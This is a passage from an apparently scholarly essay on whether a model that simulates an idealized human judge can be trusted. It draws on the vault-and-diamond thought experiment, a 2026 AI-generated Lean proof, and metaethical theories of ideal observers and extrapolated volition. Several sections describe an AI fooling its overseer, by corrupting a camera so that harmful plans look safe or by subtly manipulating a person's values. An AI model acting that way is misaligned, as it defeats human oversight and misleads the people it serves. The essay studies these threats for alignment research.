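People can also learn some new concepts from a model. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a study of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for concepts in its play that were missing from human games, and showed examples of them to four of the world's best grandmasters. All four played better afterwards. This is encouraging, but the researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another AI, so the grandmasters would not have seen any that were too messy to pass on.

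### Discoveries that people can check but not yet explain

A recent mathematical proof is a larger test of whether a judge has to understand a discovery to assess it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He produced the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

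*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. One of these programs took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of an AI coding agent, and so was an assisted judge.

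Hardly anyone can explain how the proof works. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says it is about 60,000 pages long and came with no explanatory paper. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

This is only moderate evidence that an AI can find something before anyone has the resources to explain it. The proof was a little over a week old when Landymore and McBurnett wrote about it, and Alpöge has said that most of it is probably unnecessary, so a much shorter explanation may follow.

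The proof also shows that a judge can be right without an explanation, since an overseer asked whether the hypothesis is true can now correctly answer "yes". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight and that this one has not. That may be a good reason for mathematicians to be disappointed, but it doesn't make the overseer's answer wrong.

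However, mathematical proofs are unusually easy to judge. Experts had already written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and checked the wording, so nobody had to wonder whether Claude and the mathematicians meant the same thing by it. A simple program can also check that each step of the proof follows the rules. No such proof could establish that the diamond is in the vault. A developer could prove that the camera's software always shows what is in front of the camera, but only by assuming that the memory chips work properly, and the transistor attack makes that assumption false.

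Even in mathematics, judges can fall behind. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says that a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet offered to check. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write readable accounts of them.

A list of successes is also a biased sample. De Toffoli and Duede mention several other results from 2026, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. We know about these because an AI expressed them in a form that people could assess. If a model has learned something useful about proteins or transistors that nobody can put into words, that knowledge won't appear on the list.

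Outside the worst case, the argument holds in a weaker form. Some facts probably take more work to explain than to learn. But people can check some of these facts without an explanation and learn others from the AI, so a gap in understanding doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace it. A bank that uses a model to predict audits has more reason to worry about forged letters than about unknown physics.

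### What more time, tools and people can fix

A judge who reasons carefully can still be wrong about a fact for four main reasons. She may lack evidence, concepts or computing power, or she may share a bias with everyone who checks her work. More resources help with some of these much more than others:

| Problem | Example in the vault | More time | Better tools | More people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
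| Missing evidence | She has only the footage from a corrupted camera | Helps only if she can use it to investigate | A scale under the diamond would help | One of them could go in and look |
| Missing concepts | Nobody knows about the transistor effect | Helps if she can do enough science | An AI tutor may help | Helps if one of them knows the concept |
| Limited computation | She has 10,000 possible weaknesses to check | Helps | Helps | They can divide the list |
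| Shared bias | Everyone assumes that a faulty camera shows a faulty picture | Rarely helps | Helps if the tool doesn't rely on the same assumption | Doesn't help if they all assume it |

Missing evidence is often the easiest problem to solve, and solving it can make the others irrelevant. Someone who opens the vault can see that the diamond is gone without knowing anything about transistors. But the developer has to choose a plan before the AI carries it out, when there is nothing to inspect yet. She can add more sensors, although Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this. If the AI running the security system searches for plans that look good, the owner may have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it.

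Missing concepts are harder to deal with because the judge may not know what to ask for. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because researchers had already found the concepts and chosen examples. In the vault, someone would first have to notice that the flickering lights mattered.

Extra computing power helps only while the task remains manageable. A hundred people can check 10,000 weaknesses if each person takes 100. But an operator could also hide her plan in a message encrypted with a 128-bit key. If no shortcut exists, eight billion people whose computers each try a billion keys a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all. The AI would probably be unable to decrypt the message too, in which case it has no hidden knowledge to report. The judge is at a disadvantage only if the AI has found a way to the answer that takes less computation, or can present an argument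 whose flaw takes too much computation to find.

Shared bias is the problem that adding more people is least likely to fix, because a vote can't cancel an error that everyone makes. A capable model will learn that error from their labels, as Friedl and colleagues' theorem predicts. A scale under the diamond would help, since its reading doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about cameras.

### A judge who answers "unsure"

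Perhaps a wise judge doesn't need to know everything if she knows when to doubt herself. If she realises that the camera could fail in ways she doesn't understand, she can answer "unsure", and a model that simulates her will too. The owner then gets no answer, which is better than a false assurance.

Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for the training labels. An AI critic would point out how the judge might be mistaken, and developers would penalize the reporter only for answers the judge was confident were wrong. She could often decline to give a verdict, as long as enough confident verdicts remained. But the labels would not cover the cases she skipped, so training could still produce either reporter.

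The cost becomes clearer when the owner has to act on the answers. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 plans for protecting the diamond. The judge fully understands 200 of them, all of which are safe. Another 795 are safe but too complicated for her to follow, and five would corrupt the camera in a way she can't detect. The owner uses only the plans that get a "yes":

| How the judge answers | Safe plans the owner can use | Harmful plans that get through |
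|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" about every plan she can't follow | 200 | 0 |
| "Unsure" only if something looks wrong | Nearly 995 | 5 |
| As a direct translator would, if the AI knows which plans are harmful | 995 | 0 |

The first policy is safe, but the owner loses 795 good plans, probably including the ones that would stop the cleverest thieves. She bought the AI because she couldn't devise such plans herself. The second policy keeps those plans but also lets the transistor attack through, because nothing about it looks wrong.

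Giving probabilities doesn't solve this. A well-calibrated judge would give each of the 800 complicated plans about a 99.4% chance of being safe. She would be right on average, but the owner still wouldn't know which five to reject.

The critic could also raise too many doubts. Christiano and colleagues think a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person unsure about anything. They hope methods such as debate would prevent this. If those methods failed, the judge would reject the 200 simple plans too.

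An answer of "unsure" is much less of a problem when it leads someone to investigate. A bank can order a full audit when an auditor has doubts about a borrower's accounts. The vault's owner could test each complicated plan with a piece of glass in place of the diamond, then open the door and check whether the glass was still there. This could expose the transistor attack without anyone having to learn the physics, but only if a robber tried to steal the glass.

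## When an ideal judge's verdict could settle a question of value

The vault's owner could test a plan with a piece of glass because there is a fact about where the glass ends up. No similar test would tell her whether to keep the diamond or sell it and give the money to a hospital. She could sell it and watch what the hospital achieved, but she would still have to decide whether the result was worth giving up the diamond.

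An ideal judge's verdict may therefore bear on these two questions in different ways. The classic statement of the difference comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the dialogue as a defence of separating moral values from divine commands. If we replace the gods with an ideal judge J, and piety with goodness, we get three claims:

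- **Match:** X is good if and only if J would approve of X.
- **Detection:** J would approve of X because X is good.
- **Constitution:** X is good because J would approve of X.

People who disagree about detection and constitution can both accept the match.

In the diamond case, J's verdict can only detect whether the diamond is in the vault. If we define J as someone who knows every fact, she will say the diamond is there if and only if it is. But she says so because it is there, and nothing she said could put it back if it were missing. Like anyone investigating the vault, a model must work out where the diamond is to predict her answer.

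Some philosophers think an ideal judge's approval is what makes something good. If they are right, an honest answer to "Is this good?" is the model's best estimate of whether J would approve, so a direct translator would give the same answer as a model that simulates J. The proposal's third premise, that the judge's verdicts are right, would then be true by definition, but the other two would still need support.

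### Three ideal judges

Kawall (2004), in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, discusses theories that explain morality through someone's reactions. These include divine command theories, in which that someone is God. The secular versions go back at least to the eighteenth century, since Kawall notes that philosophers have read both David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists.

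The best-known modern version is Roderick Firth's, from 1952. Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His observer knows all nonmoral facts and can picture them all vividly. She is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal person. Her knowledge is limited to nonmoral facts because, if she also knew which acts were right, Firth would be using rightness to define rightness, according to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university.

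The definition doesn't mention the speaker, so two people who argue about whether an act is right are arguing about the same thing. If "right" meant "I approve", each would only be describing their own attitude. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the ground that it allows for genuine disagreement.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives each person their own ideal judge. At this stage he is discussing what is good *for* someone, which may differ from what is morally right. The judge for a person A is A+, who is A with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in how he chooses means to his ends. We ask A+ what he would want A to seek if he were about to take A's place, not what he wants for himself, because their needs differ. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but he might well want A to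 look for some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

Railton denies that Lonnie-Plus's wanting Lonnie to drink clear fluids makes them good for him, although the account looks like constitution. On his view, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, and Lonnie-Plus bases his advice on those facts. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed physicist who gives a radioactive sample a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. She gives that figure because of the laws of physics, which would be the same without her. Railton even suggests that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs could replace A+.

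A model could therefore learn what is good for Lonnie by studying him, and developers could partly check its answers. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton expects people whose wants match their objective interests to be generally more satisfied, though he claims only a correlation. He also accepts that some people may have an objective interest in things that others find repulsive. Cruelty might be part of what is good for a cruel person, and the objection to it would then have to be moral.

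Lewis (1999) makes "us" the judge in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. On his view, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning when we imagine it as fully as possible. Valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't does not value them. Lewis therefore idealizes imagination, while Railton idealizes knowledge and reasoning.

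We can be mistaken about values on this theory, because we can be mistaken about what we would value if we imagined it properly. A model might know better than we do what we would value. But the theory seems to make values depend on us. Lewis denies that the theory implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he adds that "it comes too close for comfort".

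Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes Lewis's reply to critics who think something could be a value even though we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse. Lewis denies that this is possible and challenges them to describe a case in detail. Svavarsdóttir offers the case of someone who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean but doubts that this has great value. She concludes that Lewis has not captured our ordinary concept of value, although his theory might be a sensible replacement for it.

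She also asks what people want when they wonder whether something is valuable. If they only want the correct answer, they should welcome an oracle that supplies it. But they may want to go through the thinking and feeling themselves, and then the oracle would spoil the process, like someone who names the murderer when you are on the first page of a thriller. She suggests that defenders of theories like Lewis's should take this second view. On that view, even a perfect simulation of our ideal judgment would give us only part of what we wanted.

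It also matters who "we" are. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium as Lewis's paper, argues that an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that being able to relieve someone's pain counts in favour of doing so. On this view, anyone who reasoned by these principles would end up with the same desire, so it wouldn't matter whose ideal reasoning a model simulated.

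Smith admits that there may be no such principles. All claims that an act is right would then be false, unless we settled for a weaker notion of rightness that varied between people. Smith points out that a Berliner who doesn't want to live in Leningrad isn't making a mistake. If moral differences are like this, a model's perfect simulation of an idealized Leningrader would be no guide to how Berliners should live.

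### Judges who could be wrong about value

Robust realists hold that values, like shapes, exist independently of how anyone responds to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example of a tennis ball, which looks spherical because it is roughly a sphere. On this view, an ideal judge's verdicts would usually be right but would not make anything valuable, just as a person with excellent eyesight does not make things round by looking at them.

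A robust realist can say that the suffering of fish would matter a great deal even if every well-informed, impartial and imaginative person felt nothing about it. If Firth or Lewis is right, and these people meet his ideal conditions, there would be no further fact about whether the suffering matters for them to get wrong.

Robust realists can still use simulated judges as evidence, but they need a reason to think that the improvements help people detect value. A judge who knew every nonmoral fact about fish would know how their nerves work and perhaps what they feel, but she would still have to see that their pain matters. We could make her infallible by defining her as knowing the moral facts too. But then a model could simulate her only by working out those facts for itself, as it had to do with the diamond.

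### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should start by finding out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B.

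The full definition asks what we would want if we:

- **Knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **Thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find a much simpler way.
- **Were more the people we wished we were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
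- **Had grown up farther together.** The AI would model people as they influence one another, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell.

The AI would rely on this extrapolation only where it converges and people's wishes agree. It would also consider which of their desires people would want included.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a person's extrapolated volition. "Spread" is how unpredictable it is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by a simple majority vote.

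Yudkowsky also thinks that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all. By the time he published the essay, he had come to doubt that such rules belonged in the AI's starting instructions. He wanted those instructions only to be good enough for humanity's extrapolated wishes to replace them with something better. If those wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

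Yudkowsky's case for this depends only partly on constitution. He says he would take the reply he would give under these conditions and "call it the right answer", which sounds like constitution. But he also argues that if some moral argument would convince every open-minded person, the extrapolation would find it. This argument covers any moral truth that improved humans could recognise, but not the suffering of fish if people still felt nothing about it after knowing more, thinking faster and growing up together.

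The proposal also needs an honest source of facts. The AI has to know the diamond is in box B and use that knowledge when it works out what Fred would choose. In a mailing-list message from June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". On that description, the standard is what people would want, and the AI's current prediction of it may be wrong.

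### Delegating one day at a time

Christiano and colleagues sketch a less sweeping approach, a chain of delegates that starts with one person. Each delegate has to decide only whom to trust next. The researchers call this approach indirect normativity because the AI's goals come from a procedure for reaching judgments instead of a list of what is good.

Suppose the vault's owner wants to know whether to sell the diamond, and her AI can honestly answer simple factual questions about the futures it predicts. Here is how the first three steps might go:

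1. The AI is considering three plans for tonight. Under plan A, the owner will have eaten and slept well by tomorrow. Under plan B, she will have missed dinner. Under plan C, she looks well on camera, but the AI reports that the woman on the screen is an actor. The owner chooses to delegate to herself as she would be under plan A.
2. Tomorrow's owner doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts whom she would choose. One possible version of her spends the next day reading about hospitals, and another spends it stuck in traffic. She chooses the reader.
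3. The reader has learned how little she knows about medicine. She passes over every later version of herself and chooses a friend who has run a hospital for 20 years.

If the chain ended here, the AI would predict how much the friend would like each plan and choose accordingly. Christiano and colleagues would let the chain run much longer, because later delegates could understand things that nobody could explain to the owner tonight.

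Besides honest factual answers, the scheme relies on four assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain resources.
- It is acceptable for AIs to provide the basics and mostly wait while people work out what they want.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people would say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

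The AI only needs to know that the last delegate would want people to be alive and well, with enough resources to act on whatever they decide. It doesn't need to predict her opinions in detail. It might keep the diamond for now, since a later delegate could still sell it but might not be able to buy it back. The proposal's second premise, that the model can predict the judge well, is therefore much less demanding here than it would be for a question the AI had to settle immediately.

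Small risks could still add up. If each daily choice has a 0.1% chance of leading the chain to a bad outcome, and no later delegate can repair the damage, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, about 2.6%. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because the choices people make today affect who they will be tomorrow. Delegates can also be as cautious as people are now, and can build any tools they need. If even they can't work out what is good, Christiano and colleagues see little hope that anyone could.

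This is an argument that the last delegate is the best judge available. A robust realist could accept it and still think her verdict might be false.

### Questions that mix facts and values

Most practical questions have both factual and evaluative parts. Suppose a city council asks whether to lower the speed limit on a busy road. Drivers make 20,000 trips a day on it, and the lower limit would add a minute and a half to each, or 182,500 hours a year in total. The council should lower the limit if:

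*d* × *v* > *h*

Here *d* is the number of lives the lower limit would save each year, *h* is the number of hours of delay it would cause drivers, and *v* is the number of hours of delay worth accepting to save one life. *d* and *h* are factual, while *v* is evaluative.

Suppose the lower limit would save two lives a year, and that an ideal judge would accept 150,000 hours of delay for each. Two lives then justify 300,000 hours, so she would lower the limit. But the police count only people who die at the scene, and three-quarters of the victims die later in hospital. According to the police records, the lower limit would save only half a life a year, which justifies 75,000 hours. Here are her verdicts, along with those of a judge who would accept only 60,000 hours:

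| Judge | Told the truth (2 lives) | Told the police figure (0.5 lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | Lower the limit | Keep the limit |
| Judge who cares less about deaths | Keep the limit | Keep the limit |

The ideal judge gives the wrong verdict when she has only the police figure, although nothing is wrong with her values. The council couldn't tell from the verdict alone whether it came from her or from the judge who cares less about deaths.

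Even if an ideal observer's approval is what makes a policy right, this judge's approval does not, because Firth's ideal observer knows all the nonmoral facts and she has read only the police records. Fred's request for box A fails for the same reason, since he doesn't know all the facts either.

The council would do better to split the question. It could use a direct translator to estimate *d* and *h*, and a simulation of the ideal judge to estimate *v*. Lang and Forré's correction to an evaluator's scores separates facts from values in the same way. If nobody is sure of *d*, the council can ask at what point the judge would change her mind. She would lower the limit if doing so saved more than about 1.2 lives a year.

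However, the split is rarely this clean. The judge might accept more delay if most of the victims were children, or less if the main cost fell on ambulances. She can't give a sensible value for *v* until someone tells her such facts, and whoever chooses which facts to tell her has already judged what matters. Letting the simulated judge ask the direct translator questions would be safer, much as each delegate does in Christiano and colleagues' chain. Even then, ontology mismatch could leave the model with nothing that corresponds to some of her questions.

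### Which questions the third premise covers

For purely factual questions, such as *d* or the diamond's location, none of these theories supports relying on a judge who lacks the facts. For evaluative questions, support for the third premise depends on which theory is right:

| Theory | Whose verdict counts | What she can't be wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any ideal observer's | Which acts are right |
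| Railton | Each person's own advisor's | What is good for that person |
| Lewis | Ours, with full imagination | What is valuable |
| Smith | Anyone's who reasons by valid principles | Which acts are right, if such principles exist |
| Robust realism | Nobody's | Nothing |

Railton's advisor is reliable because of how Railton defines the facts she responds to, but her approval does not create those facts. His account of what is good for a person does not settle the speed limit by itself. A driver's advisor might want the driver to arrive sooner, while a pedestrian's would want the pedestrian to cross safely, and someone still has to weigh these aims against each other. Firth's observer could do that weighing for everyone, and Lewis's "we" could do it for people who share the relevant dispositions.

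The case for simulating an idealized overseer is therefore strongest when the question is one of value, the overseer has the relevant facts, and some form of constitution is true. If robust realism is true instead, the simulated overseer may still be the developer's best evidence about *v*, but she could be as mistaken about the worth of a life as the police were about the number of deaths.

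## Objections to trusting idealized value judgments

Firth, Railton and Lewis assume that an ideal judge is possible in principle and that her verdict would tell us something about value. Philosophers have questioned whether anyone could be such a judge and whether all such judges would agree. If either objection holds, simulating one may not settle anything. AI researchers add that someone could tamper with the judge's thinking before she reaches a verdict.

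### Whether one judge can know what every life is like

Suppose Maria has never left her village and wonders whether she would be better off as a touring musician. On a theory like Railton's, the answer depends on what she would want if she fully understood both lives, including how they feel. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could understand them all:

1. The ideal judge must know accurately what each possible life is like for the person living it.
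2. She can learn some of this only by having the experiences herself.
3. Some experiences permanently change what others feel like.
4. So no single judge can know accurately what every life is like.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example that someone who has had many kisses can't experience another the way she would if it were her first. Similarly, an ideal Maria who remembers ten years of touring can't feel the contentment of a Maria who has never wondered about life elsewhere.

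*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of the 1994 argument, contrasts a "serial" judge, who remembers everything, with an "amnesia" judge, who lives one life and forgets it before living the other. The amnesiac comes to each life fresh, but she may prefer the village while living there and the tour while touring. Someone would then have to combine her verdicts.

The best reply is to expect less of the judge. *Against utilitarianism* points out that the argument requires her to be infallible, a standard that almost any moral theory would fail. It also describes two replies from graduate theses. Stephen Campbell would have her compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that she needs to experience a life to assess it, since knowing enough facts about it may be sufficient.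 A commenter adds that if some well-informed Marias recommend the village and others the tour, the two lives may be incomparable. A theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" needn't settle every case.

These replies should satisfy a developer who wants help with large differences, such as whether Maria would be miserable on tour, but they help less with close calls. Sobel did not think his objection was fatal either, and in 2009 he still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being.

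### Whether the ideal judge speaks for the person she advises

Becoming fully informed might also change a person so much that her new wishes no longer matter to the person she used to be. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about, and that an ideal self's wishes may not. Norlin, who reviewed her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her ideal self needs emotional capacities that the woman may lack. So the ideal self might want to be tactful even though the woman sees no reason to be.

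Railton's version, in which the ideal self advises the actual one, solves part of this problem because it allows the two to have different needs. But the advisor still bases her advice on sympathies that the woman doesn't share. An advisor who was different enough might not wish her well. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel suggested that an ideal judge might find us so pathetic that it would wish us dead, though the outline dismisses this as treating an ideal system too much like a person.

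In 2009 Sobel argued that something can suit a person even if she doesn't want it yet. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream might love it, and few travellers feel threatened when locals recommend a restaurant. These examples work because the person would like the food with the tastes she already has. But the tactless woman would need a new capacity for sympathy before she responded to her friends' discomfort.

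In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu suggests treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her now. If the woman wishes she were kinder, a sympathetic advisor gives advice that reflects that wish. If she has no such wish, Rosati's objection still applies to claims about what is good for *her*, although her friends may have a moral complaint.

Shemmer (2011) gives another reply in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, arguing that an advisor can't reasonably want someone to have a desire unless that person has a rational way to acquire it. What the advisor could reliably convey therefore limits her advice. The advisor could tell the woman that her friends go home early whenever she criticises them, but might be unable to convey how they feel.

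Shemmer's limit keeps the advisor relevant to the actual person, but it also stops the advisor from using some of the knowledge that made her worth consulting. A developer would have to decide whether the model should predict the advisor's private opinion or only the advice the woman could come to accept.

### Why idealize at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch questions the reason for improving the judge in the first place. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading on your watch *made* it that time, a flat battery would not be a fault. As Sobel summarises the argument, anyone who bases value on ideal attitudes faces a dilemma:

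- **Attitudes make things valuable.** In that case the obvious attitudes to use are the ones people actually have. But people often want things that are bad for them, and replacing their actual attitudes with ideal ones looks like an ad hoc repair.
- **Ideal attitudes only track what is valuable.** Improving the judge then makes sense, for the same reason as changing the battery. But value now exists independently of her, and we no longer need a theory on which attitudes create it.

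A defender of idealization might say that ideal attitudes give the right answers, but Enoch replies that many other theories could be made to fit those answers too. She might also say that we already try to imagine our options vividly before we trust our desires, but Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent values to detect. He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that this is a large exception, since prominent defenders, including Lewis and Railton, have offered their theories in that spirit.

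Sobel's main reply is that idealization gives people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, gives the example of someone who longs to be a famous athlete but would hate the training and the publicity. This person wants an imagined life that no athlete has. Sobel says that such a desire is not, in an important sense, for the thing itself.

He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can design the test without knowing which flavour will win. These precautions are meant to get the facts about each flavour right, but her liking still determines the winner. Improving a judge can therefore have a purpose even if there is no independent fact about value for the judge to detect.

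Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that theories of this kind require idealization, but not the sort most of their defenders use.

Even if Sobel is right, his argument supports only improvements that help the judge see her options accurately, such as showing her the casino's order or a typical day in an athlete's life. It gives no reason to make her dispassionate, as Firth's observer is, or more like the person she wishes she were, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. A developer who adds these traits is making their own value judgment.

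The second half of Enoch's dilemma is less troubling for a developer than for a philosopher, because a developer may not mind if the simulated judge only tracks value, as long as it does so well. But she has no independent measure of value to check the judge against, whereas someone repairing a watch can check it against another clock.

### Many ideal judges

Even if we agree that the judge should be better informed and reason more carefully, there may be many ways to get from the same starting point to such a judge. Horne imagines an agent called Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and stimulating work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires as a marine biologist, a green-technology banker or a violent eco-terrorist.

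If one ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, she might find them equally attractive and be unable to choose. If no one person could appreciate them all, there would be several ideal Greenies, and some would be horrified by the others. Horne concludes that the actual Greenie gets no clear advice either way.

Even the order in which a judge hears arguments could matter. Let's return to the speed limit, which would save two lives a year and cost drivers 182,500 hours. A judge initially thinks that saving a life is worth 100,000 hours of delay. She will hear two arguments:

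- **Lost years.** A typical victim loses 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. If an hour stuck in a car is half as bad as an hour of life lost, saving a life is worth about 175,000 hours of delay.
- **Drivers' choices.** When drivers choose how fast to go, they accept risks that imply a figure of 60,000 hours.

She adopts the figure from each argument unless it is more than double or less than half her current one. In that case, she assumes the argument contains a mistake.

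| Which argument she hears first | Her figure after the first | Her figure after both | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost years | 175,000 | 175,000, because 60,000 now seems absurdly low | Lower the limit |
| Drivers' choices | 60,000 | 60,000, because 175,000 now seems absurdly high | Keep the limit |

She has the same information in both cases, and neither hearing the arguments again nor reflecting further would change either figure. Christiano's definition of considered judgment can similarly have more than one solution.

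We could object that an ideal judge would consider both arguments together. If she gives them equal weight by averaging 175,000 and 60,000 hours per life, she gets 117,500 and would lower the limit. But she could instead average the number of lives that would justify a million hours of delay, which is about 5.7 under one argument and 16.7 under the other. That average is 11.2, or about 89,400 hours per life, and she would keep the limit. Giving both arguments equal weight therefore doesn't settle her decision, because the result depends on which measure she averages.

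A critic otherwise drawn to idealizing theories has argued online that there may be no neutral way to choose a procedure for idealizing a person's judgment. More information seems like an improvement whatever one values, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a strong intuition against an elegant principle. A developer could use the person's own views about how to reflect, but she might be torn, or might favour a method that protects her current opinions from criticism. Asking which method she would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because the method used for that reflection could shape her answer. A cult, for example, could convince everyone who joins that joining was the best way to see clearly.

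The best reply is that the procedures may agree on most of what matters. Both of our judges would keep the current limit if lowering it saved only one life a year, and both would lower it if that saved four. They disagree only if it would save between about 1.04 and 3.04 lives a year. However Greenie reflects, she is unlikely to decide that she should devote her life to eating bricks. We use many vague concepts successfully, and "what she would want on reflection" could be another.

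Horne considers models based on democracy and trusteeship for cases where idealization procedures disagree, but concludes that the actual person is completely free to choose which ideal self to follow. This takes the choice away from the developer. It also leaves the final decision to the person whose judgment the idealization was meant to improve, a difficulty that Horne acknowledges.

### Manipulation during reflection

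In the speed-limit example, the judge heard the arguments in a certain order by chance, but someone could choose the order deliberately. Christiano and colleagues imagine a subtler attack by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. The marketer makes a ten-second advertisement. The viewer notices nothing wrong, but five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes much of her time to making them. An AI that judges outcomes by her considered opinion will count the advertisement as a success and have no reason to warn her.

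The honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues hope to build would not solve this problem. It could confirm that she was safe and that she had watched an advertisement. But they want it to answer only questions whose answers people can understand, so it would not distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons she can't understand from random events in her surroundings.

The proposed solution relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose the viewer could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and had no strong preference among them beforehand. In 999 of the resulting histories, she later thinks a world full of paperclips would be terrible, but in the one with the marketer's advertisement, she thinks it would be marvellous. An AI that averages the verdicts from all 1,000 histories will reject the paperclips, even if nobody understands how the advertisement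 worked or realises that it was manipulative.

To defend her, the AI has to consider what the marketer might have done instead. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an AI could reliably answer such questions, even if it could honestly report what it expects to happen. They call the approach their best guess and say it needs much more work.

They also give their own counterexample. Suppose people can reason properly only in air very similar to what they are used to. Small changes have no obvious effect at first, but their reasoning slowly goes wrong in ways too subtle for an observer to notice. An AI considers 1,000 mixtures of gases and finds that people keep reasoning well in only ten of them. If it averages the verdicts people reach, those from the other 990 mixtures will dominate. Unlike in the advertisement example, the unusual verdict here is the sound one rather than the corrupted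 one.

Christiano and colleagues would therefore presume in favour of the average verdict but allow exceptions for good reasons, such as when one set of conditions most resembles those in which people have always lived. They would not simply favour the default conditions, because these might include an advertisement that a marketer has already chosen. They expect fairly simple reasoning and slow, cautious change to handle the influence of the air, because no one is using the air to outwit anyone.

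Either rule could discard a rare insight. Suppose only one history in 1,000 includes someone who thinks of a sound argument that the suffering of fish matters a great deal. Averaging would discard her conclusion along with the paperclips, and the conditions in which she thought of it might not be especially familiar. To keep the argument and reject the advertisement, the AI would have to distinguish good reasons from mere influence.

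Christiano discussed this distinction with a sceptic online. The sceptic imagined an attacker whose AI has a long philosophical conversation with Christiano, apparently in good faith, while choosing its words to convert him to moral theory X. Christiano's own AI would need a way to tell this from an ordinary conversation. It might flag anything that the other person would not naturally say, but then people who had sincerely changed their minds would look suspicious, and moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think.

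Christiano preferred to look at the effect of each message. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If the attacker drafts several messages and predicts which will be most persuasive, an equally capable defender can make the same prediction.

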